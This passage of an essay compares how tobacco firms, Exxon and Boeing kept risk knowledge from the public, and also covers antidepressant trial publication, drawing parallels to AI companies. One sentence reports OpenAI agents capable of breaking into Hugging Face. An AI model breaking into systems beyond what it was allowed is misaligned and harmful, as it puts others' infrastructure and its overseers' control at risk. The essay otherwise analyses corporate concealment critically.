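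These questions don't measure how many people use the strongest models, because a person who asks voice mode about the weather counts the same as a programmer who runs several agents all day. According to figures Sam Altman gave in August 2025, fewer than 1% of free ChatGPT users used a reasoning model on a given day before OpenAI launched GPT-5 that month. Reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, were then the company's most capable. Among paying ChatGPT Plus subscribers, the figure was 7%. After the launch, which made the choice of model largely automatic, the shares rose to 7% of free users and 24% of Plus subscribers.

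The figures are more than a year old and come from the company, so they are a poor guide to the exact shares today. But they suggest that price was only part of the obstacle, because on a typical day more than nine in ten subscribers didn't use the better model available to them. Some had no need for it, and others may not have known which name in the menu referred to the stronger model. Changing the default setting got more people to use the stronger model within a few days than a long list of test results in a system card could have.

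### The case for the ordinary user

A sceptic could accept all of Karpathy's facts and draw the opposite conclusion. Perhaps ordinary users judge correctly what AI does for them, and enthusiasts are wrong to assume that what happened to programming will soon happen to everything else. A nurse can be right that a chatbot is only mildly useful to her, even if a programmer finds it astonishing. Pew asked people how helpful chatbots had been to them personally, which they can judge better than any expert.

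Decent evidence supports this view. Karpathy himself accepts that the most dramatic progress has not been in everyday uses such as search, writing and advice. Naam's data on ordinary work inside AI companies also support the view. Enthusiasts can also be wrong about their own productivity, as METR's trial of programmers showed.

But ordinary users can also draw the wrong conclusions from their own experience. Someone who tried a free chatbot once in 2024 and gave up may have judged it correctly but still be wrong about what a current one could do for them. People can also find a chatbot helpful without noticing its mistakes. The sceptic's argument is therefore strongest for people who regularly use a recent model for work they know well.

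Experience of using AI is much weaker evidence on questions about danger, or about AI's effects on other people. Nobody could have learned from asking a chatbot for recipes that OpenAI's agents were capable of breaking into Hugging Face. A nurse's experience is good evidence about whether AI helps with nursing, but hardly any evidence about whether AI can find flaws in the hospital's computer systems. That ability could affect the nurse's patients whether or not anyone on the ward uses AI.

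## Tobacco and oil companies: research kept from the public

People can't learn from their own experience that smoking causes lung cancer, because the disease usually takes decades to appear, or that burning petrol warms the planet. The public depended on research to learn about both harms, and some of the people who understood it best worked for the companies selling the products. Those companies privately accepted much of what independent scientists were finding, but publicly treated the matter as unsettled for decades.

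### The cigarette companies' answer to the cancer findings

In 1950, researchers in Britain and the United States reported that people with lung cancer were much more likely than other patients to have smoked heavily. In December 1953, Ernst Wynder and two colleagues reported that they had painted cigarette tar on the backs of mice and that 44% of the mice developed cancer.

That month, the heads of several large American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and hired a public relations firm, Hill & Knowlton. On 4 January 1954 they ran an advertisement called "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers. They told readers there was no proof that smoking caused lung cancer and that they believed their products were not injurious to health. They also promised to fund research through a new body, the Tobacco Industry Research Committee.

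In February 1953, Claude Teague, a chemist at R. J. Reynolds, reviewed the published studies and told the company that they tended to confirm a link between lung cancer and heavy, prolonged smoking.

Some of the executives may have sincerely doubted the link in 1954, though this defence gets weaker with each later year. The evidence was new, results in mice may not hold for people, and the eminent statistician Ronald Fisher, who was also a paid adviser to the industry, was still disputing the link several years later.

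### What the companies wrote and what they told the public

The table sets some of the companies' internal findings beside later public statements on the same subject.

| Company | Inside the company | In public | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| R. J. Reynolds | 1953: Teague links heavy smoking to lung cancer | 1954: joint statement that there is no proof | 1 |
| R. J. Reynolds | 1962: the chemist Alan Rodgman calls the evidence against cigarettes overwhelming | 1984: advertisements present the health question as an open debate | 22 |
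| Brown & Williamson | 1963: the company's top lawyer, Addison Yeaman, writes that nicotine is addictive | 1994: the chief executive tells Congress he believes it is not | 31 |
| Philip Morris | Early 1980s: the psychologist Victor DeNoble finds that rats will press a lever to get nicotine | 1994: the chief executive tells Congress the same | More than 10 |

Yeaman was writing while a committee appointed by the US Surgeon General, the government's chief spokesman on public health, was reviewing the evidence on smoking. Brown & Williamson considered giving the committee its research on nicotine and decided not to. In January 1964 the committee concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men, but it classed smoking as a habit rather than an addiction. It might have done so even if it had seen the company's research. The Surgeon General did not call nicotine addictive until 1988.

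The companies could mostly rely on creating doubt about the danger rather than denying it outright. The best-known line in the tobacco documents, "Doubt is our product," comes from a 1969 Brown & Williamson memo, whose author explained that doubt was the best way to compete with the facts in the public's mind. (*Tobacco industry playbook*, an encyclopedia article, wrongly attributes the memo to R. J. Reynolds.) In 1972 Fred Panzer, who worked for the industry's lobby group, described its strategy as creating doubt about the health charge without denying it. *Taming Tobacco* (2026), a blog post on the campaign, explains that the companies wanted politicians to feel unable to act and smokers to feel unsure.

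Calling for more research was clever because scientists often have good reasons to do the same. A reader of a single advertisement couldn't have told whether the company was being careful or stalling. The memos are damning because they show what the people behind the advertisements believed.

### A leak, then lawsuits

Merrell Williams, a paralegal at a law firm that worked for Brown & Williamson, secretly copied thousands of pages of the company's documents. In May 1994 the New York Times reported on some of them, and Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco, received a box of about 4,000 pages from a sender who called himself "Mr. Butts". The university put the papers online in 1995.

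Lawsuits produced far more. Minnesota sued the tobacco companies in 1994 and forced them to hand over tens of millions of pages, including many they had tried to protect as confidential communications with their lawyers. In November 1998 the largest companies reached a settlement with 46 states that required them to put their documents online. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) estimates that the settlement required payments of $200 billion to $240 billion in its first 25 years.

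In 2006, after a long trial, a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled that the tobacco companies had conspired to deceive the public. Her ruling is better evidence than a few quotations from such an enormous archive, which could mislead because anyone searching it will look for the most embarrassing pages. At trial, the companies had every opportunity to supply the context.

The length of the gap depends on what the public was missing. People could read about the link between smoking and cancer from 1950 and had an official verdict by 1964. The companies' own views stayed hidden for about 41 years, from Teague's review in 1953 to the leak in 1994. On nicotine, 25 years passed between Yeaman's memo and the Surgeon General's conclusion. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* concludes from this history that transparency is not enough, because companies can distort public understanding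 even when good evidence is available. The tobacco industry persuaded many people that the link with cancer was an open question, even though the research was in medical journals the whole time.

### Exxon's forecasts of global warming

In July 1977 the scientist James Black told the management committee of Exxon, the American oil company, that carbon dioxide could make the Earth hotter than at any time in at least 150,000 years. Exxon later built a serious climate research programme. In 1999 it merged with another oil company, Mobil, to form ExxonMobil.

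In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes tested how much the company's scientists had understood. They searched 32 internal documents and 72 peer-reviewed publications and found 12 that forecast temperature over time and gave the carbon dioxide levels behind the forecast. Seven were internal memos from 1977 to 1985, and five were peer-reviewed publications from 1985 to 2003. Of the 16 forecasts in these documents, the company's scientists had modelled 12 themselves, usually with academic colleagues, and had taken the other four from outside researchers.

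For each forecast, Supran and colleagues compared the predicted warming per decade with the warming observed from the year of publication to 2019, or to the end of the forecast if that came sooner. They counted a forecast as accurate if the 95% confidence interval for the difference included zero. Ten of the 16 forecasts (63%) were accurate by this test. Some documents gave high, low and central versions of the same forecast, and if each graph or table is counted only once, ten of 12 (83%) were accurate. The study's headline range of 63 to 83% comes from these two counts.

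A forecaster can understand the climate perfectly and still get the temperature wrong by misjudging how much fuel people will burn. A second test corrects for this by working out how much warming each forecast implies for a doubling of carbon dioxide:

implied warming = 3.7 × ΔT / ΔF

The test compares the warming per doubling of carbon dioxide implied by each forecast with that implied by what happened. This is 3.7 × ΔT/ΔF, where ΔT is the change in temperature, ΔF is the change in the heating effect of human activity in watts per square metre, and 3.7 is the heating effect of doubling carbon dioxide in the same units. Suppose a forecast has 1 °C of warming from 2 watts of extra heating, but the world gets only 1.5 watts and warms by 0.75 °C. The forecast was 0.25 °C too high, but both results imply 1.85 °C per doubling, so the forecaster got the relationship between heating and warming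 right. Of the 16 forecasts, 12 passed this test.

Forecasts with wide error bars pass these tests more easily, so Supran and colleagues also calculated a skill score, which compares a forecast's error with the error from assuming no warming at all. If the world warms by 0.20 °C a decade and a forecaster predicted 0.25 °C, the forecast's error is 0.05, the no-warming error is 0.20, and the skill is 1 − 0.05/0.20, or 75%. The company's 16 forecasts averaged 67%, while 18 academic and government forecasts from 1970 to 2007 averaged 69%. One forecast from 1982, which Exxon circulated to its managers in a briefing marked as proprietary, scored 82% even though it narrowly failed the test on warming per decade.

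The 16 forecasts are weaker evidence than 16 independent ones would be, because seven came from a single model in 1985 and would all do well if that model was good. But the study's conclusion doesn't depend on Exxon's scientists having been exceptional. They evidently knew about as much as other climate scientists, which was enough to know that the company's product was warming the planet.

Between 1979 and 1985, Exxon scientists estimated that human-caused warming would become detectable around 2000, give or take five years. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, announced in 1995 that it had detected a human influence. Yet in 1999 the company's chief executive, Lee Raymond, told the public that climate forecasts relied on "completely unproven climate models, or, more often, sheer speculation". In 2004 ExxonMobil was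 still saying that uncertainties limited its ability to judge the human role.

### Journal articles for scientists, advertisements for everyone else

Exxon did not keep most of this research secret. The forecast with the highest skill score, 99%, appeared in a 1985 report for the US Department of Energy. Company scientists also contributed to the IPCC's reports. When journalists accused ExxonMobil in 2015 of hiding what it knew, the company replied that it had openly researched and discussed climate change for nearly 40 years. It listed more than 50 peer-reviewed articles and told critics to "read all of these documents and make up your own mind".

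For *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)*, Supran and Oreskes (2017) read 187 documents, including 36 "advertorials" (paid advertisements written like opinion articles) from the New York Times. They coded whether each document acknowledged or doubted that climate change is real and caused by people. One of them coded all the documents. As a check, both independently coded a random sample of 36 from the full set and agreed on the overall position 89% of the time.

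| Type of document | Number | Took a position | Acknowledged | Only expressed unreasonable doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed | 72 | 47 | 39 (83%) | 1 (2%) |
| Internal | 32 | 20 | 16 (80%) | At most 1 (5%) |
| Other publications | 47 | 35 | 23 (66%) | 6 (17%) |
| Advertorials | 36 | 26 | 3 (12%) | 21 (81%) |

The remaining documents in each row mixed acknowledgement with doubt or expressed doubt that was reasonable at the time. Supran and Oreskes treated doubt that the world was warming as reasonable up to 1990, and doubt that people were the cause as reasonable up to 1995, because the IPCC reached its conclusions on these questions in those years.

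This rule greatly changes the count for the internal documents, almost all of which date from before 1990. Without it, only three of the 18 that take a position acknowledge human-caused warming without reservation, while 11 are mixed and four express doubt. The 80% figure therefore makes the private memos sound more certain than they were. Exxon's scientists thought more carbon dioxide would warm the planet, but many also stressed how much was still unknown.

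The journal articles make a better comparison with the advertorials, because in the late 1990s and early 2000s the company was publishing both. In 1997 alone, while governments were negotiating the Kyoto agreement on emissions, it ran nine advertorials that promoted doubt. In one, Mobil wrote that "the science of climate change is too uncertain to mandate a plan of action". Few newspaper readers would have thought to check a technical journal for a different answer.

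The advertorials also left out a risk to investors. If governments limit emissions, oil companies may own reserves that they can never sell. Supran and Oreskes found that 24 of the other documents discussed this risk, but none of the advertorials did.

They concluded that the company had "contributed quietly to climate science and loudly to raising doubts about it". Mulvey (2017) quoted this line in *ExxonMobil Attacks New Study That Exposes Its Climate Deception…Again*, a post on a campaign group's blog. Even if ExxonMobil's defence is true of its work in journals, it does not justify what the company said in newspapers.

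### ExxonMobil's reply

Vijay Swarup, a vice president of ExxonMobil, replied in the same journal with *Comment on 'Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)'* (2020). He objected that the study covered less than 3% of the available advertorials and blurred the difference between Exxon and Mobil. He also cited a critical review of the method by the academic Kimberly Neuendorf.

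The first objection is weaker than it sounds. In *Reply to Comment on 'Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)'*, Supran and Oreskes (2020) point out that at most 4% of the advertorials took a position on global warming. Readers couldn't have learned anything about the climate from advertisements about something else. Still, the original sample came from a collection that the environmental group Greenpeace had compiled, according to Inside Climate News' *Exxon Turns to Academia to Try to Discredit Harvard Research*, and Greenpeace might have favored the worst examples. Supran and Oreskes responded by examining 1,448 advertisements, including ones they had missed, and report a stronger result.

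The objection that Exxon and Mobil were separate companies is more serious, but Mobil's own documents mostly answer it. Many of the advertorials, including those from 1997, were published before the merger, and a memo in Exxon's files doesn't show what anyone at Mobil knew. Supran and Oreskes respond by citing a 1983 report in which Mobil acknowledged considerable scientific uncertainty but warned that doubling carbon dioxide could warm the planet by 1.7 to 3.3 °C and might lead to restrictions on fossil fuels. In 1995 Mobil also co-wrote a guide to climate science for an industry group that rejected the arguments of those who denied that greenhouse gases cause warming. Two years later Mobil told newspaper readers that nobody knew what role those gases might play.

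Swarup didn't mention that ExxonMobil had paid for Neuendorf's review as part of its defence against lawsuits. The funding doesn't make the review wrong, and Supran and Oreskes aren't neutral either. They have advised on some of the lawsuits and support campaigns urging investors to sell their shares in fossil fuel companies. The documents are public, so anyone can repeat the count without having to trust either side.

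On the most natural count, the oil gap lasted 38 years, from Black's briefing in 1977 until journalists published Exxon's internal documents in 2015. Here, too, the public could have learned the science much earlier, at the latest from the IPCC's reports of 1990 and 1995. Journalists published the Exxon documents before most of the lawsuits began, whereas the courts forced out most of the tobacco documents. Scimex's *ExxonMobil mimicked the tobacco industry in its climate change communications* describes a later Harvard study, which found that by the mid-2000s the company had already moved from explicit doubt to talking about climate change as a "risk", and had shifted responsibility onto consumers. Even so, Raymond's successor, Rex Tillerson, still said in 2015 that climate models "simply are not that good".

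### Four ways to control what people know about a risk

Companies can keep people from understanding a danger without keeping a report secret. In *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development*, Ezell and Bucknall draw on the history of the tobacco, drug and chemical industries to distinguish four practices, which they argue can also impede the management of AI risks.

Companies can influence what research takes place. In 1970 R. J. Reynolds closed a laboratory where its scientists had been studying the effects of smoke on animals, and dismissed the staff. Companies can also use money to influence outside research. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that AI companies directly influence the evidence about their products, partly through their close ties to universities.

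Companies can also control who sees the results. Philip Morris made DeNoble withdraw a paper on nicotine in 1983 and shut his laboratory the next year. A confidentiality agreement kept him from speaking about the research until 1994. AI employees objected to this sort of restriction in their 2024 open letter. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and Bergstrom, 2025) cites a report that Meta employees have accused the company of suppressing research on child safety.

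Even after evidence becomes public, a company can affect whether people believe it. An internal Exxon memo from 1988 recommended emphasising the uncertainty in the science, and the advertorials did so for years. Readers may also give an argument more credit than they should if they don't know who is making it. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* reports that a 2024 article on AI policy had 17 authors, five of whom had ties to for-profit companies that the article didn't disclose. Readers should have been told about those ties, though the arguments may have been sound.

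Finally, companies can avoid acknowledging a risk they already recognise. The cigarette executives did this before Congress in 1994, and ExxonMobil did it when it claimed not to know whether people were warming the planet. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020), which compares large technology companies with the tobacco industry, cites a Reuters report that Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" in AI research. That is much milder than anything in the tobacco memos, though it could have made some papers sound more reassuring than their authors intended.

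If courts punish companies for hiding what they knew, executives may decide that it is safer not to find out. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* predicts that companies with good safety practices will reduce their legal risk by publishing them. That may well be right for those companies, but one that suspects its product is dangerous has more to fear from its own research. Ezell and Bucknall consider several remedies, including protecting whistleblowers, limiting confidentiality and requiring companies to run experiments. The first two would have helped DeNoble to publish, but only the third could have stopped Reynolds from closing its laboratory before the scientists had finished.

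## The Boeing 737 MAX: a design change pilots were not told about

Unlike the cigarette companies, aircraft manufacturers have to prove that their product is safe before they sell it. In the United States, an airline can't put a new airliner into service until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has certified the design, which the FAA has its own engineers and test pilots to examine. Yet in 2017 the FAA certified Boeing's 737 MAX without fully understanding a piece of its flight-control software, and for the next 17 months airlines flew the plane with pilots who mostly didn't know the software existed. The software played a central part in two crashes that killed 346 people.

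The fullest account of what went wrong is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Staff of the committee's Democratic majority wrote it after an 18-month investigation in which they collected about 600,000 pages of records. They are harsh on both Boeing and the FAA, but they quote many internal emails, so readers can judge some of the evidence themselves.

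### What the software did and why Boeing added it

In 2011 Boeing faced a more fuel-efficient rival from Airbus and believed it had no time to design a new plane. It decided to put larger engines on the existing 737, a 1967 design that sits low on its wheels. The old engines hung just 17 inches above the ground, so Boeing had to mount the new ones further forward and higher.

This changed how the plane handled at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the angle gets too large, the wing loses lift and the plane stalls. On the MAX, adding engine power at a high angle tended to push the nose up further. During one manoeuvre that the FAA requires in testing, the control column also went slack when pilots should have felt steady resistance. Boeing tried adding small metal vanes to the wings, but they didn't solve the problem, so it turned to software called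 the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). According to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022), MCAS was meant to make the MAX handle like earlier 737s.

MCAS worked in three steps:

1. A sensor near the nose measured the angle of attack.
2. If the reading was too high, the flight computer moved the horizontal stabilizer, a small adjustable wing at the tail, to push the nose down.
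3. If the pilots corrected this but the reading stayed high, the computer did it again.

The plane had a sensor on each side, but MCAS used only one at a time. A false reading from that sensor could make MCAS repeatedly push the nose down in a plane that was flying normally. Pilots could stop it by using two switches to cut electrical power to the stabilizer, if they worked out what was happening in time.

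Boeing had already built a safer version of MCAS for a military tanker, the KC-46. That version took readings from at least two sensors, moved the stabilizer only once per activation, and let pilots override it by pulling back on the control column.

### How Boeing made it more powerful

At first, MCAS on the MAX could move the stabilizer by no more than 0.6 degrees. It activated only at high speed and under high G-force, as in a sharp manoeuvre, so a false reading from one sensor during ordinary flight would not have set it off.

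In early 2016, test pilots found that the MAX also handled badly near a stall at low speed, and Boeing extended MCAS to deal with this. A stabilizer has less effect at low speed, so Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees per activation. It also removed the requirement for high G-forces, which low-speed stalls don't involve. Two uncorrected activations could now move the stabilizer by 5 degrees, which would have taken nine under the old limit.

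Boeing did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if one or more parts failed. This was probably its most serious engineering mistake, because the existing analysis described a much weaker system that was harder to trigger.

### Who knew what at each date

The table follows the knowledge of MCAS from the first simulator tests to the message in which Boeing explained it to airlines.

| Date | At Boeing | Outside Boeing |
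|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | In a simulator, a test pilot takes more than 10 seconds to respond to an unexpected activation and calls the result "catastrophic" | No sign that the FAA, airlines or pilots hear of it |
| June 2013 | Employees plan to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an older system | FAA staff get limited information, which presents MCAS as a modification |
| December 2015 | An engineer asks whether MCAS is vulnerable to the failure of one sensor | The FAA does not hear of the question |
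| 30 March 2016 | The programme's leaders approve the more powerful MCAS | About three hours later, Boeing asks an FAA official to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The official agrees, unaware of the redesign |
| June 2016 | Engineers raise concerns about repeated activation and false readings; colleagues decide against a redesign | The FAA does not hear of the concerns |
| March 2017 | Boeing gets its certificate | Airlines begin flying the MAX in May |
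| 10 November 2018 | Boeing describes MCAS in a message to airlines | Airlines get the explanation 12 days after the first crash |

The slow reaction in the 2012 simulator test came from a professional test pilot. Boeing's records give a typical reaction time of about four seconds, which is also what FAA guidance assumes, so the test didn't show that most pilots would lose control. But airline pilots who had never heard of MCAS could easily have been slower than the test pilot. Boeing repeated the finding in six versions of an internal document between 2015 and 2018. The public learned of it at a congressional hearing in October 2019, almost seven years after the test.

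The employees who met in 2013 worried that presenting MCAS as new might lead to "greater certification and training impact". They decided to keep calling it MCAS within Boeing but describe it elsewhere as part of Speed Trim, an existing system that also adjusts the stabilizer. This was technically accurate, but it made MCAS sound more familiar than it was.

Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per plane if the FAA required pilots to train for the MAX in a simulator. Southwest had ordered 200 planes and had options on another 191, so the requirement could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million on that contract alone. The FAA instead approved a computer course that it expected to take about two hours.

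### How Boeing's employees certified Boeing's plane

The FAA doesn't have enough staff to check every part of an airliner, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to do much of the checking on its behalf. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans, or 87%, to Boeing.

Delegation is reasonable because Boeing's engineers know its planes better than anyone, and handing over routine checks should leave the FAA free to concentrate on whatever is new or dangerous. But the FAA has to know which parts those are, and it depends on the manufacturer to tell it. (Auditors of AI companies can face the same problem.) The FAA had kept the right to approve both of the safety assessments that covered MCAS. It delegated approval of the first to Boeing in December 2016 and of the second in January 2017, about two months before it certified the plane.

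The Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew some of the most important facts. At least four knew about the 10-second reaction. One agreed to the 2013 plan for describing MCAS, and one asked about the single sensor. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that any of them told the FAA, but accepted that they were not always required to.

They may also have been afraid to speak up. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the authorised employees who responded said they perceived "undue pressure", and 29% were concerned about the consequences of reporting it. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and foreign aviation authorities, concluded in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that Boeing had put undue pressure on these employees, according to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report*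 (2019). The panel also found that the FAA had assigned too few specialists to the MAX (Insurance Journal, 2019). With more specialists, the FAA might have asked about MCAS even if nobody at Boeing had brought it up.

### Two crashes and the estimate between them

On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air crew flew a MAX from Denpasar to Jakarta with a newly fitted, refurbished sensor. The sensor gave false readings, and MCAS kept pushing the nose down. A third pilot, travelling in the spare cockpit seat, told the crew to use the cutout switches. After landing, the captain recorded several warning messages in the maintenance log but did not mention the stabilizer or the switches.

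A different crew flew the same plane the next morning. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. Three pilots had known how to handle the fault the night before, and a fuller log entry might have saved the flight.

Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors and blamed a combination of design flaws, inadequate training and maintenance problems (Euronews, 2019). According to Molloy (2019), in *Lion Air Flight 610*, they concluded that Boeing was the catalyst but that the crash would not have happened without the other factors. This seems fair, but an airliner's design has to allow for bad repairs and incomplete logs, because both are inevitable.

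On 6 and 7 November, Boeing and the FAA warned pilots about faulty sensors without naming MCAS. The FAA had named it in a draft and then deleted the mention. Boeing explained MCAS to its customers on 10 November, after airlines asked about it.

In December, the FAA estimated that if Boeing didn't fix the software, the MAX would have 15 more fatal crashes over the lifetime of the fleet, killing more than 2,900 people. The FAA still let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix.

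One can see how officials might have justified this. If the 15 crashes were spread evenly over 40 years, for example, there would be one every 32 months, and the FAA expected to have new software well before then. The risk should also have been lower at first, when airlines had fewer of the planes. But Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, 89 days after the date on the estimate, killing all 157 people on board. A second crash so soon strongly suggests, but doesn't prove, that the estimate was too low. The FAA grounded the MAX three days after the crash, after China, the European Union and Canada had acted.

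Passengers couldn't decide for themselves whether the risk was acceptable, because the FAA didn't publish its estimate. Even Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, told the committee's staff a year later that he wasn't familiar with the details.

Telling pilots about MCAS did not fully solve the problem. Flight data indicate that the Ethiopian crew used the cutout switches but struggled to move the stabilizer by hand at high speed. They apparently turned the power back on, and MCAS activated again. By then the main problem was the design itself, which could not be fixed by informing airlines.

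### Boeing's defence

Boeing told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that it had not hidden MCAS from the FAA or its customers. It said its employees had repeatedly mentioned the system by name over many years and had explicitly called it new. It also said it had told regulators that MCAS had been extended to low speeds, and that FAA staff had observed the more powerful version during test flights.

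Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, said the company had left MCAS out of the manual because the manual was meant to give pilots what they needed to fly the plane rather than details of its systems. Boeing assumed that a malfunction would look like a runaway stabilizer, an emergency pilots already train for, and that they would respond with the usual procedure. This reasoning has some merit, because long manuals can bury important information and the crew flying from Denpasar saved their plane with that procedure.

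But a faulty sensor also set off several other warnings, including false ones about speed and altitude. American accident investigators found that Boeing had never tested how pilots would cope with all these warnings at once. Muilenburg's explanation also doesn't fit the notes from 2013, in which employees gave cost, certification and training as their reasons for playing down MCAS.

Boeing's claim to have followed the rules is harder to dismiss. After the Lion Air crash, FAA staff reviewed how the agency had certified MCAS and found gaps in what Boeing had told the agency, but no violations. If the staff were right, the fault lay mainly with the rules.

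In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing also admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about the speeds at which MCAS could operate. Prosecutors charged one of them, Mark Forkner, but a jury acquitted him in 2022.

### Knowledge that nobody put together

Much of the gap was not deliberate secrecy. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer for the MAX, approved the more powerful MCAS in March 2016. He told the committee's staff he hadn't known that it relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to react. Others at Boeing knew each of these facts. Teal may have had reasons to understate what he knew, but his account is plausible because none of the engineers he relied on for advice reported to him.

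Some engineers were wrong about the system. In June 2016, one asked what would happen if the sensor gave a faulty reading, and a colleague replied, probably sincerely, that MCAS would shut down immediately. The sensor gave faulty readings in both crashes, and MCAS did not shut down immediately in either.

The FAA had the same difficulty. If Boeing is right that FAA staff observed the new version in flight, some people at the agency knew about the redesign, but the official who approved the change to the manual did not. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, as quoted by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, found that information about MCAS reached "disconnected groups", which made its implications hard to recognise. None of the 88 papers that Boeing and the FAA produced on particular issues during certification was specifically about MCAS.

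In other cases, one responsible person or team knew the facts but kept them from outsiders. In August 2017 Boeing learned that an alert meant to warn pilots when the two sensors disagreed did not work on most MAX planes. It decided to wait until 2020 to fix the alert, and prepared a notice to airlines but never sent it. The software supplier thought Boeing had told the airlines. Boeing delivered about 200 planes with the broken alert before the Lion Air crash, and told the FAA about the problem only after the crash. A disclosure rule could have closed this gap, because people at Boeing knew what was wrong. It would have helped less with MCAS as a whole, because few people at the company fully understood the system.

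### How aviation usually keeps such gaps short

Aviation has unusually good ways of learning from accidents. Under an international agreement, the country where a plane crashes leads the investigation, and other countries can take part. Australia, for example, appointed a representative to Indonesia's investigation of the Lion Air crash, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain involving Boeing 737*. These investigations are meant to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame. Investigators normally issue a preliminary report within 30 days and aim to publish a final one within a year.

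Indonesia published its final report on 25 October 2019, just within that limit. Ethiopia took until December 2022, and American and French investigators objected that its report paid too little attention to the crew's performance. Even a fast crash investigation starts only after people have died, so aviation also needs ways to find problems earlier.

Mandatory reports are one of these. American airlines have to report many mechanical failures to the FAA within days, and manufacturers must report certain defects within 24 hours of confirming them. OpenAI took 29 days in the case of the Medicare portal. CNN searched the FAA's public database and found at least 216 reports since 2004 of angle-of-attack sensors that had failed or needed repair, replacement or adjustment. Anyone could have learned from these reports that the sensors were unreliable, but seeing why this was so dangerous on the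 MAX also required knowing how MCAS worked.

The other main source is the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which lets people report mistakes and hazards in confidence. It exists partly because of a 1974 crash near Washington that killed 92 people. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had narrowly missed the same mountain because of the same misunderstanding, but the warning had not spread beyond their airline. The Lion Air captain's incomplete log entry was a similar failure to pass on a warning.

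The FAA pays for the ASRS, but NASA has run it since 1976, so pilots don't have to report their mistakes to the agency that can punish them. NASA removes identifying details from the reports. The FAA promises not to fine pilots or suspend their licences for an unintentional violation if they report it within 10 days. This protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes, and pilots can use it only once every five years. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send in about 100,000 reports in a typical year, and the total has passed two million.

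The protection encourages honesty, but it also affects what people report. A pilot who has broken a rule has more reason to write than one who has noticed something odd, so the number of reports about a problem is a poor guide to how common it is. NASA doesn't verify most reports, and once it has removed the names, nobody can ask the writer questions. Its analysts must also pick out the important reports from an average of more than 270 a day, and only some reports enter the public database.

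After the Lion Air crash, several American pilots complained about the MAX through the ASRS. One captain called the manual "inadequate and almost criminally insufficient". Others said the nose dropped unexpectedly just after they switched on the autopilot. MCAS worked only with the autopilot off, so those incidents probably had a different cause. The complaint about the manual was more relevant, but it attracted little attention until journalists searched the database after the second crash.

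Pilots who had not heard of MCAS before November 2018 could not have reported a problem with it by name. Boeing's engineers knew the most about it, but the ASRS was not designed for them. Congress tried to fix this in December 2020. It extended whistleblower protection to manufacturers' employees and required manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can control an important function of the plane without a command from the pilots.

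## Antidepressant trials: a gap measured from the regulator's files

The FAA depended on Boeing to tell it what was new about the 737 MAX. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines for sale in the United States, gets a more complete record. A company seeking approval for a drug must give the FDA the results of all its mid- and late-stage trials, including the ones that went badly. Doctors mostly learn about drugs from medical journals, which contain only the trials that someone chose to write up and an editor chose to accept. Researchers can therefore compare the two records to calculate how much better a drug looks in the journals than in the FDA's files.

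*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) made this comparison for 12 antidepressants. Erick Turner knew what the FDA's files contained because he had reviewed psychiatric drugs there. In 2004, when many people were calling for a public register of all drug trials, he replied in *A Taxpayer-Funded Clinical Trials Registry and Results Database* that the FDA already had a register.

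### Why the FDA has a fuller record than the journals

Before a trial that will support an application, the company sends the FDA a protocol stating what it will measure and how it will analyse the results. Afterwards it must report the results of that analysis and hand over the raw data, which the FDA's statisticians use to check the company's figures. The company can't hide a disappointing trial from the FDA, because the FDA knew about it in advance.

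It also can't change a trial's main outcome after seeing the results. Suppose a company tests a drug that does nothing and measures ten unrelated outcomes, each with a 5% chance of a false positive. The chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If the company could choose its main outcome afterwards, it would have that 40% chance of making the drug look effective, rather than the 5% chance it has when it must name the outcome beforehand.

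### What the journals left out

The FDA approved the 12 drugs, which include Prozac and Zoloft, between 1987 and 2004. Its files on them covered 74 trials that compared a drug with a placebo, in 12,564 patients. Turner's colleagues had obtained the reviews of eight of the drugs through freedom of information requests, and the reviews of the other four were on the FDA's website. None of this was secret by 2008, but hardly any doctors would have looked for it.

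Turner and colleagues then looked for a journal article on each trial. They searched databases and the reference lists of review articles, asked the manufacturers, and finally sent them certified letters with a deadline for replying. To confirm that an article and an FDA review described the same trial, they compared details such as the doses, number of patients, trial length and lead investigator's name.

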